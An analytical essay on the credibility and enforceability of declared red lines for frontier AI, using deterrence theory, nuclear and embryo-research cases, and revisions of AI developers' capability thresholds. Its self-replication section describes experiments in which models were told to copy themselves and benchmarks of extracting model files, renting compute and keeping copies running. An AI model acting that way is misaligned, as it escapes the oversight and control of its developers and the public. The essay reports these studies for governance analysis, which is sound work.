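# What makes a declared red line for frontier AI credible and enforceable

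## What a red line is and when a target will respect it

A red line is a publicly declared limit with a stated or implied consequence for whoever crosses it. Governments have long drawn red lines around borders, allies and weapons programmes. More recently, scientists, ministers and technology companies have begun to draw them around frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of the harms they fear could not be undone. The limits under discussion cover, for example, AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI help with biological weapons. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines that urged governments to agree on a set of them.

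Some declared limits have constrained their targets for decades, while others failed the first time someone tested them. A red line is credible when its target, the party it is meant to constrain, expects to face the consequence if it crosses the line and no punishment if it doesn't. It is enforceable when someone can detect a crossing and has the power to impose the consequence. A target may believe a bluff, so a line can be credible without being enforceable. A government may also have ample power to punish a crossing but fail to convince anyone that it will.

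### The parts of a red line

A red line has a limit, a consequence, and up to three parties: a drawer who declares it, a target whose conduct it should constrain, and an enforcer who would impose the consequence. One actor can fill more than one role. In August 2012, President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government that moving or using its chemical weapons would cross a red line. The United States was both drawer and enforcer, and the Syrian government was the target. Obama said the consequences would be enormous but did not specify them.

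Scholars of nuclear weapons include the consequence in the definition of a red line. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, describe red lines as limits on nuclear capabilities beyond which a state must risk a punitive response. The word "risk" fits because punishment is never certain and the target has to guess at the odds. Writers on AI often leave the consequence out. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit. A developer tempted to cross such a line will also want to know what the consequence would be and who would impose it.

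The term "red line" is also used loosely for norms, legal bans, risk thresholds and warning signs. A norm is a shared expectation that nobody in particular declared or promised to enforce. A legal ban, such as the European Union's prohibition of public social scoring by AI, has a text, penalties and officials to apply them. A ban can serve as a red line, and may be the sturdiest kind, but a red line can also rest only on the word of a president or a chief executive. Risk thresholds are more permissive. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying thresholds that frontier AI systems must not cross "without effective mitigation", which means a developer may cross one if it adds adequate safeguards. A warning sign forbids nothing. If a model under test starts to hide its work from the testers, the developer has a reason to look harder, but its response after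 that is not fixed in advance.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Red lines for AI fall into three kinds, according to what they limit.

A line on uses limits what people may do with AI. For example, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance of public spaces restricts the police force or company that runs the system, even if the system is able to do it. A line on behaviour limits what the AI system itself does, whatever its user has asked for, such as "AI systems must not copy themselves without human approval". A line on capabilities limits what a model is able to do, whether or not it has ever done it. For example, it could prohibit companies from building a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

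The kinds of red line are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single danger. For biological weapons, a use line forbids people to make one with AI's help, a behaviour line requires every system to refuse such requests, and a capability line forbids building a model that could usefully help. Nuclear red lines are mostly about capability. Altman and Miller's list of possible lines includes enriching uranium, constructing a weapon and conducting a test, all of which a state can do without attacking anybody. A capability line has the advantage of applying early, but the enforcer then has to act before the target has done any harm, which makes punishment harder to justify.

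Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other experts discussed the first two kinds in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, published in March 2025. They expect authorities to enforce use lines mainly through penalties after the fact, as with most rules on human conduct. For behaviour lines, they also want design requirements, licensing or certification before release. The OECD essay goes further and would require developers to prove in advance that a system will stay behind the line. It concedes that this is probably impossible for many current large language models, because nobody can trace their outputs to causes well enough and users keep finding prompts that get around their safeguards. The essay treats this as a reason to redesign the systems. A developer could answer that a rule nobody can prove they comply with amounts to a ban on the technology. Much of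 the dispute over behaviour lines is about which of these responses is more reasonable.

Russell and his colleagues say that a good red line should meet three criteria. It should be clear, with the prohibited behaviour well defined and measurable. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that a violation does severe harm and plainly breaks social norms. It should also be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, places and times. They acknowledge that several of their own examples fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on what the user already knows and intends. Prohibitions on defamation and discrimination are not universal, since the law on both differs between jurisdictions.

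Clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality are all characteristics of the limit itself. The paper discusses enforcement separately, listing fines, liability, monitoring and automatic shutdown among the means and acknowledging that differing jurisdictions and scarce resources are obstacles. Clarity matters a great deal to enforcement, and obvious unacceptability probably helps too, because an enforcer will find it easier to punish what everyone condemns. The case for universality is weaker, because one country that firmly applies a rule to the companies on its territory can constrain them without an international agreement, although it may worry about what their foreign rivals do in the meantime.

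### Lines for others and lines for oneself

Unlike Obama, who drew his red line for someone else, AI companies have mostly drawn theirs for themselves. After the Seoul summit, 20 technology organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company that makes such a commitment both draws the line and is its target. It usually also runs the tests that would show whether it has reached the line and decides what to do about the result, and often no one has the role of enforcer.

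The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of what makes such a promise believable in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. He argued that a commitment consists in giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable because it can no longer retreat. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if its soldiers had died there, it would have been practically impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. Schelling thought this made the city one of the most secure outposts of his time. A government can also limit its own ability to back down. In April 1940 the Swiss army gave every soldier a written order that Switzerland would fight if attacked, and that he should treat any instruction to the contrary, from any source, as enemy propaganda, so a later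 government that wanted to surrender would have had trouble getting its soldiers to believe the order.

Leaving options open weakens a commitment. The Western commitment to West Berlin was tightly defined, but the commitment to the city as a whole was ambiguous, so when the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could decide that they weren't obliged to use force. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had counted on this. He also described how a target can wear down a limit in small steps. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. Making too many commitments weakens them as well. Schelling wrote that if the US Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small territory it cared about, it would "cheapen the currency". In *China's Red Line Inflation Problem*, the economist Stephen Roach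 says that both Beijing and Washington now declare long lists of red lines.

By Schelling's standard, a red line that a company sets for itself is credible roughly to the extent that the company gave something up by setting it. If the board can easily revise the limit without consequence, the company has given up nothing, however sincere the promise was.

### The target's calculation

Economists who study law enforcement have a simple model that combines these factors. Let B be what the target gains by crossing the line, and C what it would lose from the punishment, in the same units. Let v be the chance of punishment if the target crosses, which is the chance that someone detects the crossing multiplied by the chance that the enforcer then acts. Let f be the chance of punishment if the target complies, either because the enforcer misreads the evidence or because it always intended to punish.

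A target that crosses can expect B − vC. A target that complies can expect −fC, since it gains nothing and may still suffer. Complying is the better choice when −fC is larger than B − vC, or, rearranged, when

(v − f) × C > B

In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey article for a dictionary of economics, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) derive the same condition for a person deciding whether to break the law. In their model, the punishment is a fine, and f comes from wrongful convictions.

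Suppose crossing is worth 100 to the target and punishment would cost it 400. If the chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of enforcement after detection is 0.4, then v is 0.2. With no risk of punishment for compliers, the left side is 0.2 × 400 = 80, which is less than 100, so the target crosses. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 0.7, v rises to 0.28 and the left side to 112, so the target complies. But if the target then comes to believe that it runs a 0.1 chance of punishment even when it complies, the left side falls to (0.28 − 0.1) × 400 = 72 and the target crosses again, although the quality of inspection and the severity of the punishment haven't changed.

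With these stakes, the target complies only if v exceeds f by more than 0.25. If the chance of enforcement is 0.25 or lower, even perfect detection leaves v too small for the target to comply. Much work on AI governance focuses on detecting violations. That work is necessary, but it helps only when the target thinks someone will act on what the inspectors find.

The term people forget is f. Schelling argued that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implicit assurance that the speaker will not shoot a man who stops. In the preceding chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he writes that the pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with showing in 1986 that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence in the same way as missing the guilty, because both reduce what a person gains by obeying the law.

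Some experimental evidence supports this. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another, while the experimenters varied the odds of wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal. Both errors led to more stealing, but wrongful punishment had the stronger effect. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion. A fine hurts more when a person has gained nothing from stealing, so a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the possibility of being fined while innocent. The difference disappeared once they held the expected benefit of stealing constant in utility terms. A theft game is limited evidence about how a government or a company with billions at stake would behave, but it suggests that the model, if anything, understates the damage done by a false accusation.

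Rizzolli and Stanca also report an objection from the economist Henrik Lando. Someone who may be blamed for another person's crime runs that risk whether or not he commits one himself, so the risk doesn't affect his choice. Similarly, if an accident at one AI company would bring the same restrictions on the whole industry, a careful company cannot avoid them by being careful, and the prospect gives it little reason to stay behind its own line. In the model, f weakens deterrence when compliance fails to protect a target from punishment that is supposed to be for its own conduct.

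This reasoning assumes that the target weighs costs and gains, and nobody will be able to measure B or C precisely for a real AI company. The probabilities are the target's own estimates, so if a drawer is determined to punish but has not conveyed this to the target, the target will assume a low v.

### The enforcer's calculation

The chance of enforcement depends on a decision the enforcer must make after the crossing, when the harm it wanted to prevent may already have happened and punishment will bring new losses. Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist who models international crises, states that carrying out the threat must be in the threatener's interest if the opponent refuses to comply. The enforcer acts only if punishing would harm it less than the combined value of its stake in the matter and the harm from being seen to back down.

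Suppose an enforcer would lose 60 by punishing a violation, and its stake in the matter is worth 30. It will punish if it would lose more than 30 in reputation, votes or customers by backing down, and otherwise it will let the matter rest. The target cannot observe these quantities, so when it puts the chance of enforcement at 0.4, it is estimating the probability that the enforcer's stake and its losses from backing down together exceed its losses from punishing.

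Because of this second condition, an enforcer that finds inspection expensive can't simply rely on harsher punishment instead. In the basic theory that Polinsky and Shavell survey, an authority can raise the fine, cut back on detection and keep the same level of deterrence. In the last case above, the target crossed because the left side was only 72. Doubling the punishment to 800 raises it to 144, and the target should comply. But a harsher punishment is usually harder for the enforcer to carry out. If doubling it halves the chance of enforcement from 0.4 to 0.2, v falls to 0.14 and the left side becomes (0.14 − 0.1) × 800 = 32, so the target has less reason to comply than it had under the milder threat. Schelling made the same observation about threatening general war over minor infractions. The threat would have worked very well if the Soviets had believed it, but they would have expected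 one more chance. A leading AI company would likewise doubt a threat to shut it down for a late safety report.

The properties that make a red line work each change one or more of these terms.

| Property | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Raises the chances of detection and enforcement; lowers f |
| Verifiability | Raises the chance of detection; lowers f |
| Consequences fixed in advance | Raise the chance of enforcement |
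| Audience costs | Raise the enforcer's price of backing down |
| Reciprocity | Lowers B |
| Assurance | Lowers f |

Specificity appears in several places because a vague limit causes several problems. Inspectors do not know what to look for, the enforcer can use the vagueness to avoid acting, and a target that believes it has complied may find that others read the limit differently. Reciprocity, an arrangement in which each party keeps to the line as long as its rivals do, is the only property that mainly affects the gain from crossing. An AI company that crosses largely gains a lead over its competitors, and that lead will be short if its crossing frees them to cross as well.

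In the simplest case of the model, a company that draws a line for itself faces no enforcer, so v is zero and any gain is enough to justify crossing. An audience of customers, staff, investors or voters can take the enforcer's place if they would punish the company for breaking its promise. C then consists entirely of their displeasure. How much displeasure a company should expect is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mainly in political leaders.

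### Judging whether a line held

A red line has held if the target had the means and a motive to cross it but did not. It has collapsed if the target crossed it and the threatened consequence did not follow, or if whoever drew the line moved or abandoned it to avoid acting. If the target crosses and the enforcer punishes it, the line has failed to prevent that crossing, but later targets have more reason to take it seriously. Many cases fall between success and failure. In a study of threats made on behalf of allies between 1895 and 1985, Danilovic (2001) counts compromise as a separate outcome.

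Syria shows why this is needed. After a large sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Obama turned to Congress for approval and then accepted an arrangement brokered by Russia. Roach calls the episode a failed test of American credibility. By the definition above, the line collapsed because the threatened punishment never came. But a new demand that Syria give up its chemical weapons replaced it. Schelling called this kind of threat, meant to make someone act, compellence, and a threat meant to keep someone from acting deterrence. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on the legal limits of such threats, notes that the success of compellence is easier to judge, because the target either does the specific thing by the deadline or does not. With deterrence, the target may hold back for reasons unrelated to the threat. Most proposed red lines for AI are deterrent, so the absence of violations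 would prove little about whether the threat worked. Developers may have stayed behind the line because they feared the consequence, could not yet cross it, or did not want to.

Scholars can study the same crises and disagree widely about whether deterrence worked. In the 1980s and early 1990s, two pairs of political scientists examined the same set of international crises. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 in which a state had threatened to defend another against attack, and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of these as cases of deterrence and found at most two successes among them. The two pairs defined success in the same way but differed in how much evidence they required that the attacker had meant to attack and the defender had meant to defend.

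Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that the cause was selection effects rather than sloppy coding. A crisis enters the record only because some state chose to start it after considering how likely the defender was to fight. When the defender's resolve was already clear, most potential challengers did not start a crisis, and those that did wanted the prize badly enough to accept a serious risk of war. Any further threats the defender made during the crisis therefore faced an unusually determined opponent and tended to fail. So among recorded crises, the most credible threats should fail most often. By excluding cases in which the threats looked half-hearted, Lebow and Stein had kept those in which failure was most likely.

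The compliance model produces the same effect. Suppose 100 targets face one line, their gains from crossing are spread evenly between 0 and 200, and (v − f) × C is 112 for all of them. About 56 have gains below 112, so they don't cross and leave no historical record. The other 44 cross. Anyone who looks only at the crossings will conclude that the line was useless, although it stopped more than half of the targets. If (v − f) × C rises to 160, only 20 will cross, but the record will still contain only failures.

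Drawers also distort the record by choosing which lines to declare. Schelling noted that the United States hardly needed to tell the Russians that it would fight for California. Threats that everyone already believes are left unspoken, so the declared ones tend to be the doubtful ones. Declaring a line is also risky, because an adversary can simply ignore it, as Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail*, written while Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border. A drawer who fears this may prefer lines that nobody is about to cross, which produces a record of easy successes. For example, an AI company that sets its limit far beyond what its current models can do will keep its promise for some time without effort. These biases run in opposite directions, and there is no general way to tell which dominates in a given set of cases.

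One remedy is to count the targets that never acted. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, did this for American threats to sanction states that seek nuclear weapons. The policy looks poor if judged only by the sanctions Washington actually imposed, since these have not been effective at halting programmes already under way. Miller looked instead at countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, including those that never started a programme. In the late 1970s Congress wrote the threat into law and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. From then on, states that depended heavily on the United States were deterred from starting, and only insulated, inward-looking regimes with little to lose still pursued the bomb. We would expect this pattern if a more credible threat had raised v for everyone, with C large for some states and small for others.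 The evidence is observational, however, and other things changed in those decades too. AI offers no comparable record, because there are few leading developers and declared limits are only a few years old. The nearest substitute is to follow a single line through time and, when the target's behaviour changes, check what had changed in the odds of detection or the rewards for crossing.

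## Specificity: saying exactly where the line is

A red line is specific when two people who know the same facts would agree on whether a given act crosses it. A limit on Iran's enriched uranium, stated in kilograms, meets this test, unlike a warning that Iran must not come close to a bomb.

Specific limits are easier to defend partly because rivals can settle on them without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such choices focal points, because each person picks them expecting the other to do the same. Limits in war can work the same way. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though they negotiated no such deal during the war. Schelling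 noted that "no gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Zero stands out from other quantities as a river stands out on a map, and once an army has crossed the river, there is no obvious next place to stop it.

Small steps work so well against a vague limit because punishing any one of them harms the enforcer more than letting it pass. Suppose punishing would do the enforcer 60 units of harm, and its whole stake in the matter is worth 80. It will punish a single crossing that takes everything. If the target takes the same prize in ten equal steps, the enforcer's stake in each is only 8, so it lets each one pass and loses all 80. An enforcer with foresight would respond to the first step to protect the other nine, but it would have to persuade its allies, voters or board that the first step begins a series. A specific line makes that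 easier. If one of the steps visibly crosses a declared limit, the enforcer also loses reputation by doing nothing, and once that loss exceeds 52 units, punishing that step alone is worthwhile.

### The gaps in a line

States seldom cross a red line openly. Dan Altman's *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) describes how they instead look for a gap in the line, take what they want through it, and leave the other side to choose between accepting the loss and starting a fight. Four weaknesses create such gaps. If a line is imprecise, the target can argue about whether an act crosses it. If it is incomplete, it blocks one way of getting what the target wants but leaves another open. If it is unverifiable, the target can cross it in secret. If it is arbitrary, nothing sets the chosen point apart from those near it, so a small move past it looks harmless. Both sides exploited gaps in the Berlin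 blockade of 1948. The Soviets closed the roads and railways without firing on anyone, and the Western powers then supplied the city by air, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down unarmed planes.

A red line can be drawn at many points in a nuclear programme, and Altman and Miller treat choosing among them as a separate problem. A ban on testing is easy to monitor because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but a state that tests already has a bomb. A ban on building a weapon comes at the right moment, but the work can take place in an ordinary-looking workshop, where it is hard to detect. Limits on enrichment can be exact because inspectors can measure it in the large plants where it happens, but they also restrict material that has civilian uses, and any particular percentage can look arbitrary.

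An exact red line does not help if the enforcer would rather not act. In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan wrote to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, warning him not to enrich uranium beyond 5%. Within about two years American officials believed Pakistan had crossed that limit. But the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and continued its aid until 1990.

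### Iran's 20% uranium

On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said the world must stop Iran before it finished the medium stage of enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction to 20%. That share is 0.7% in natural uranium and must reach about 90% for a bomb, but most of the work lies in the early stages, so a country with uranium at 20% has done roughly nine-tenths of it. Netanyahu didn't give a weight, but Israeli officials and outside analysts took him to mean about 240 to 250 kilograms of 20% uranium in gas form, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

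Iran went on making 20% uranium but kept its stock below that amount. By November 2013, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had produced about 410 kilograms and still had about 196 as gas. It had sent most of the rest to be converted into uranium oxide, a solid used in fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges enrich gas, so the oxide did not count towards the limit. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued in April 2013 that Iran had in effect crossed the line anyway, because it could turn the oxide back into gas fairly quickly.

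Meanwhile Iran expanded what the line left out. Between August 2012 and November 2013, it increased the number of first-generation centrifuges installed at its main plant at Natanz from about 9,300 to about 15,400 and added about 1,000 of a more powerful type. With more centrifuges, a country needs less time to turn any given stock into bomb material. The line was incomplete, in Altman's terms, because it limited only the stock and so allowed the danger to grow without Iran crossing it.

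Iran could have crossed the line but did not, so by this report's definition the line held. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, because Iran also needed reactor fuel and was negotiating with the United States over sanctions. An interim agreement in November 2013 ended 20% enrichment for several years. Iran resumed it in January 2021, and by 2022 its stock had passed the amount Netanyahu had in mind. It was also enriching to 60%, a level he had not mentioned. Israel did not openly attack the enrichment plants until June 2025. Netanyahu's limit probably influenced Iran's behaviour in 2013, when an Israeli strike seemed likely, but it had no lasting effect on its own.

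### The 14-day rule

The 14-day limit on research with human embryos is a more encouraging case. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for the new field. Its 1984 report recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at around day 15. After that an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so some people regard this as the point when an individual begins to exist. Others on both sides of the moral debate thought the choice arbitrary. Warnock stressed that a number was practical because anybody can count days.

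Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which prohibits keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest, not counting time in a freezer. The rule thus names the biological event that people cared about and adds a deadline that an inspector can check against a laboratory's records. A regulator licenses every project, and a researcher who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to ten years. Several other countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines.

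For its first 25 years, the 14-day rule on human embryo research barely constrained scientists, because no laboratory could keep an embryo developing for much more than a week. The absence of violations in those years is therefore no evidence that the rule worked. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos to day 12 or 13. They had a strong scientific reason to continue, because the weeks that follow are among the least understood in human development, but they ended the experiments to comply with the rule.

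Pressure to move the line soon followed. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion of whether to allow it. In November 2024 the British regulator proposed a limit of 28 days, which would require amending the Act. Since 2023 researchers have also used stem cells, without fertilisation, to grow structures that closely resemble a two-week-old embryo, and it is unclear whether the British limit covers them.

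Laboratories have had both the means and a motive to cross the British limit since 2016, and it has still constrained them. But the professional society loosened its guideline within five years of the first experiments that approached it. A society can revise its guidelines by committee, while Parliament has to debate and pass a bill. The society's change was an amendment rather than a collapse, because it was not made to excuse someone who had broken the rule. AI developers have gone through a similar sequence in much less time.

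### Has AI crossed the self-replication line?

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) included a threshold for self-replication. A model would need stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it succeeded half the time on a listed set of tasks. The tasks represented basic abilities that an AI system would need to gather resources and survive without human help. The test was exact, but its relation to danger was unclear. Under a later version, a model would cross the threshold if it passed half the tasks at least one time in ten. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found this difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for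 ASL-3.

Two months later Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They took two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, gave them software for running commands on a computer, and instructed them to copy themselves. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy of the model was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

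Whether the models in Shanghai crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people expressly approve and help. The Shanghai models could clearly copy themselves without help. But the experimenters had told them to, and had given them a machine that already held their files, with nothing to stop them. Copying a folder and starting a program takes a few commands. The scientists in Beijing instead feared a system that steals its files from a guarded server, pays for computers elsewhere and resists attempts to shut it down.

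Later tests measured these abilities separately. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining money and computing power, extracting a model's files, installing copies and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only 9 families. Models could rent cloud computers and extract files past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in about two years.

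These scores date from 2025, and today's models are far more capable, but the dispute still exposes a problem with the line. "Self-replication" sounds like a single event, as a nuclear test is, but in practice it is a series of abilities that models acquire one at a time. If a line names only the general idea, developers can cross it in small steps, none of which is clearly a violation.

### The threshold for automated AI research

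Anthropic has had even more difficulty defining a threshold for automated AI research, and has reworded it several times. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds their more capable successors, speeding up progress until no one can manage it.

| Date | What would count as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No threshold yet, only an early guess at one: a model whose theft would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme |
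| October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up progress |
| March 2025 | The same two tests, now as separate thresholds with different safeguards |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
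| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed |

The single threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) combined two different levels of ability, since a model might replace a junior researcher long before it transformed the field. Splitting them made the line clearer, and the company also put a number on the higher one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimates that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run were worth another 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year, so two years of such progress in one would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

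The threshold is less exact than it looks because the last of the three factors was an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2 rather than 3, average progress was about 24-fold a year and the threshold falls to about 550-fold. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything that happened in a given year and still disagree on whether the world had crossed the line.

The lower threshold, the entry-level researcher, was the first that models reached or nearly reached. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the company's wider case for low risk in this area inadequately supported. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic removed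 the lower threshold in a rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that also dropped the company's pledge to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a model that reached the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The company no longer commits to this, although it had already begun to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by its strongest models. Williams and Freund also report one of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite, that when crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. A vague threshold makes this temptation worse, because the company can give in to it without stating anything false.

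The February wording lasted five weeks. Readers noticed that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. These differ a great deal, since doubling research effort does not usually double progress. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the first. It told the public that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

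The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the hardest to follow. Suppose AI's abilities have been growing 9-fold a year, and that growth would now have slowed to 3-fold a year without help from AI systems, but with their help it stays at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because 9-fold growth would otherwise have taken two years. This meets the rate condition under the April wording, but not under the wording that took effect on 8 July, because progress is no faster than before. To meet the new condition, growth would have to reach 81-fold a year, which is two years' growth at the earlier rate. The company reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway process, and that a steady trend gives no sign of one. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

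In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that applied the new wording. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. In May it had also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" capable groups make them to models that can "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists. Anthropic said that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

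The new weapons threshold is more specific than the old one. The company describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and says how rare the specialists the team lacks must be. It also lowered the scale of harm that counts, from far beyond the COVID-19 pandemic to comparable with it. But a model that arguably met the old description falls short of the new one, and the company made the change when models were close to the threshold.

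It would be unfair to read every revision as an attempt to avoid commitments, because the April version added a second way to reach the research threshold and each change came with a reason. Still, the pattern fits what Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* about AI companies generally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects its developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. On that view, the thresholds reflect the company's current judgement and do little to constrain what the company does. More careful drafting cannot solve this while the company writes the thresholds that are meant to bind it.

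Anthropic could report one of its smaller lapses because the rule it broke contained a number. Its first policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It responded by extending the interval to six months, which it defended as a way to avoid rushed testing.

### Does a concrete line drift away from the risk?

Many AI researchers doubt that better wording would help. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, and asked whether any made sense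 for automated AI research.

Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they split on whether red lines were a good answer to it. A former employee of a leading company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some thought that companies' compliance would be very hard to verify. Others worried that a line would be drawn so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to achieve anything. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI has taken over research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds.

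The sample can't show what the field as a whole believes, so the interviews are more useful for the arguments they contain. Of the 182 people the team invited, 25 took part, and the team found ten of those through personal contacts and recommendations. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts.

The main argument against specific red lines came from a forecasting researcher, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but people fear a runaway process that no single test captures. The red line on Iran's uranium supports this argument. It set a concrete limit in kilograms, but Iran increased the danger by adding centrifuges.

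The 14-day rule is a counterexample. A count of days is a very concrete limit, yet it has stayed close to what it stands for because human embryos develop on much the same schedule everywhere and researchers cannot slow them down. How well a specific line holds up therefore depends on whether the party it binds controls the things it leaves out. Iran did, and AI developers do too. They can change their algorithms, their training data and the tools they give a model, so a test score that indicated danger last year may indicate something else now. Even the embryo rule has begun to drift in the one area where scientists gained that kind of control, which is research on structures that are not legally embryos.

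Anthropic's experience also casts doubt on the objection's assumption that an abstract line would stay closer to the risk. "Dramatic acceleration" described the danger well, but the company had to decide what it meant, and its answer changed three times in 2026. The meaning of an abstract line can change while its wording stays the same, and outsiders will find that harder to see than a change to a number.

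Whoever draws a red line can reduce the problem by using both an abstract description and a concrete test, as the British Act does with the primitive streak and the fourteenth day. For AI, the description would state what must not happen, and the test, set well below that point, would require the developer to stop and look. Anthropic's first policy took a similar approach, calling for tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, designed to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. The company later dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing could not support such predictions. It kept a cruder early warning, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such a test can be wrong about the danger and still be useful if failing it leads to an inspection rather than a punishment.

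### Counting computation instead

The most exact measure available to regulators is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training begins, whereas a capability test can only be run on a model that already exists. An outsider can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran.

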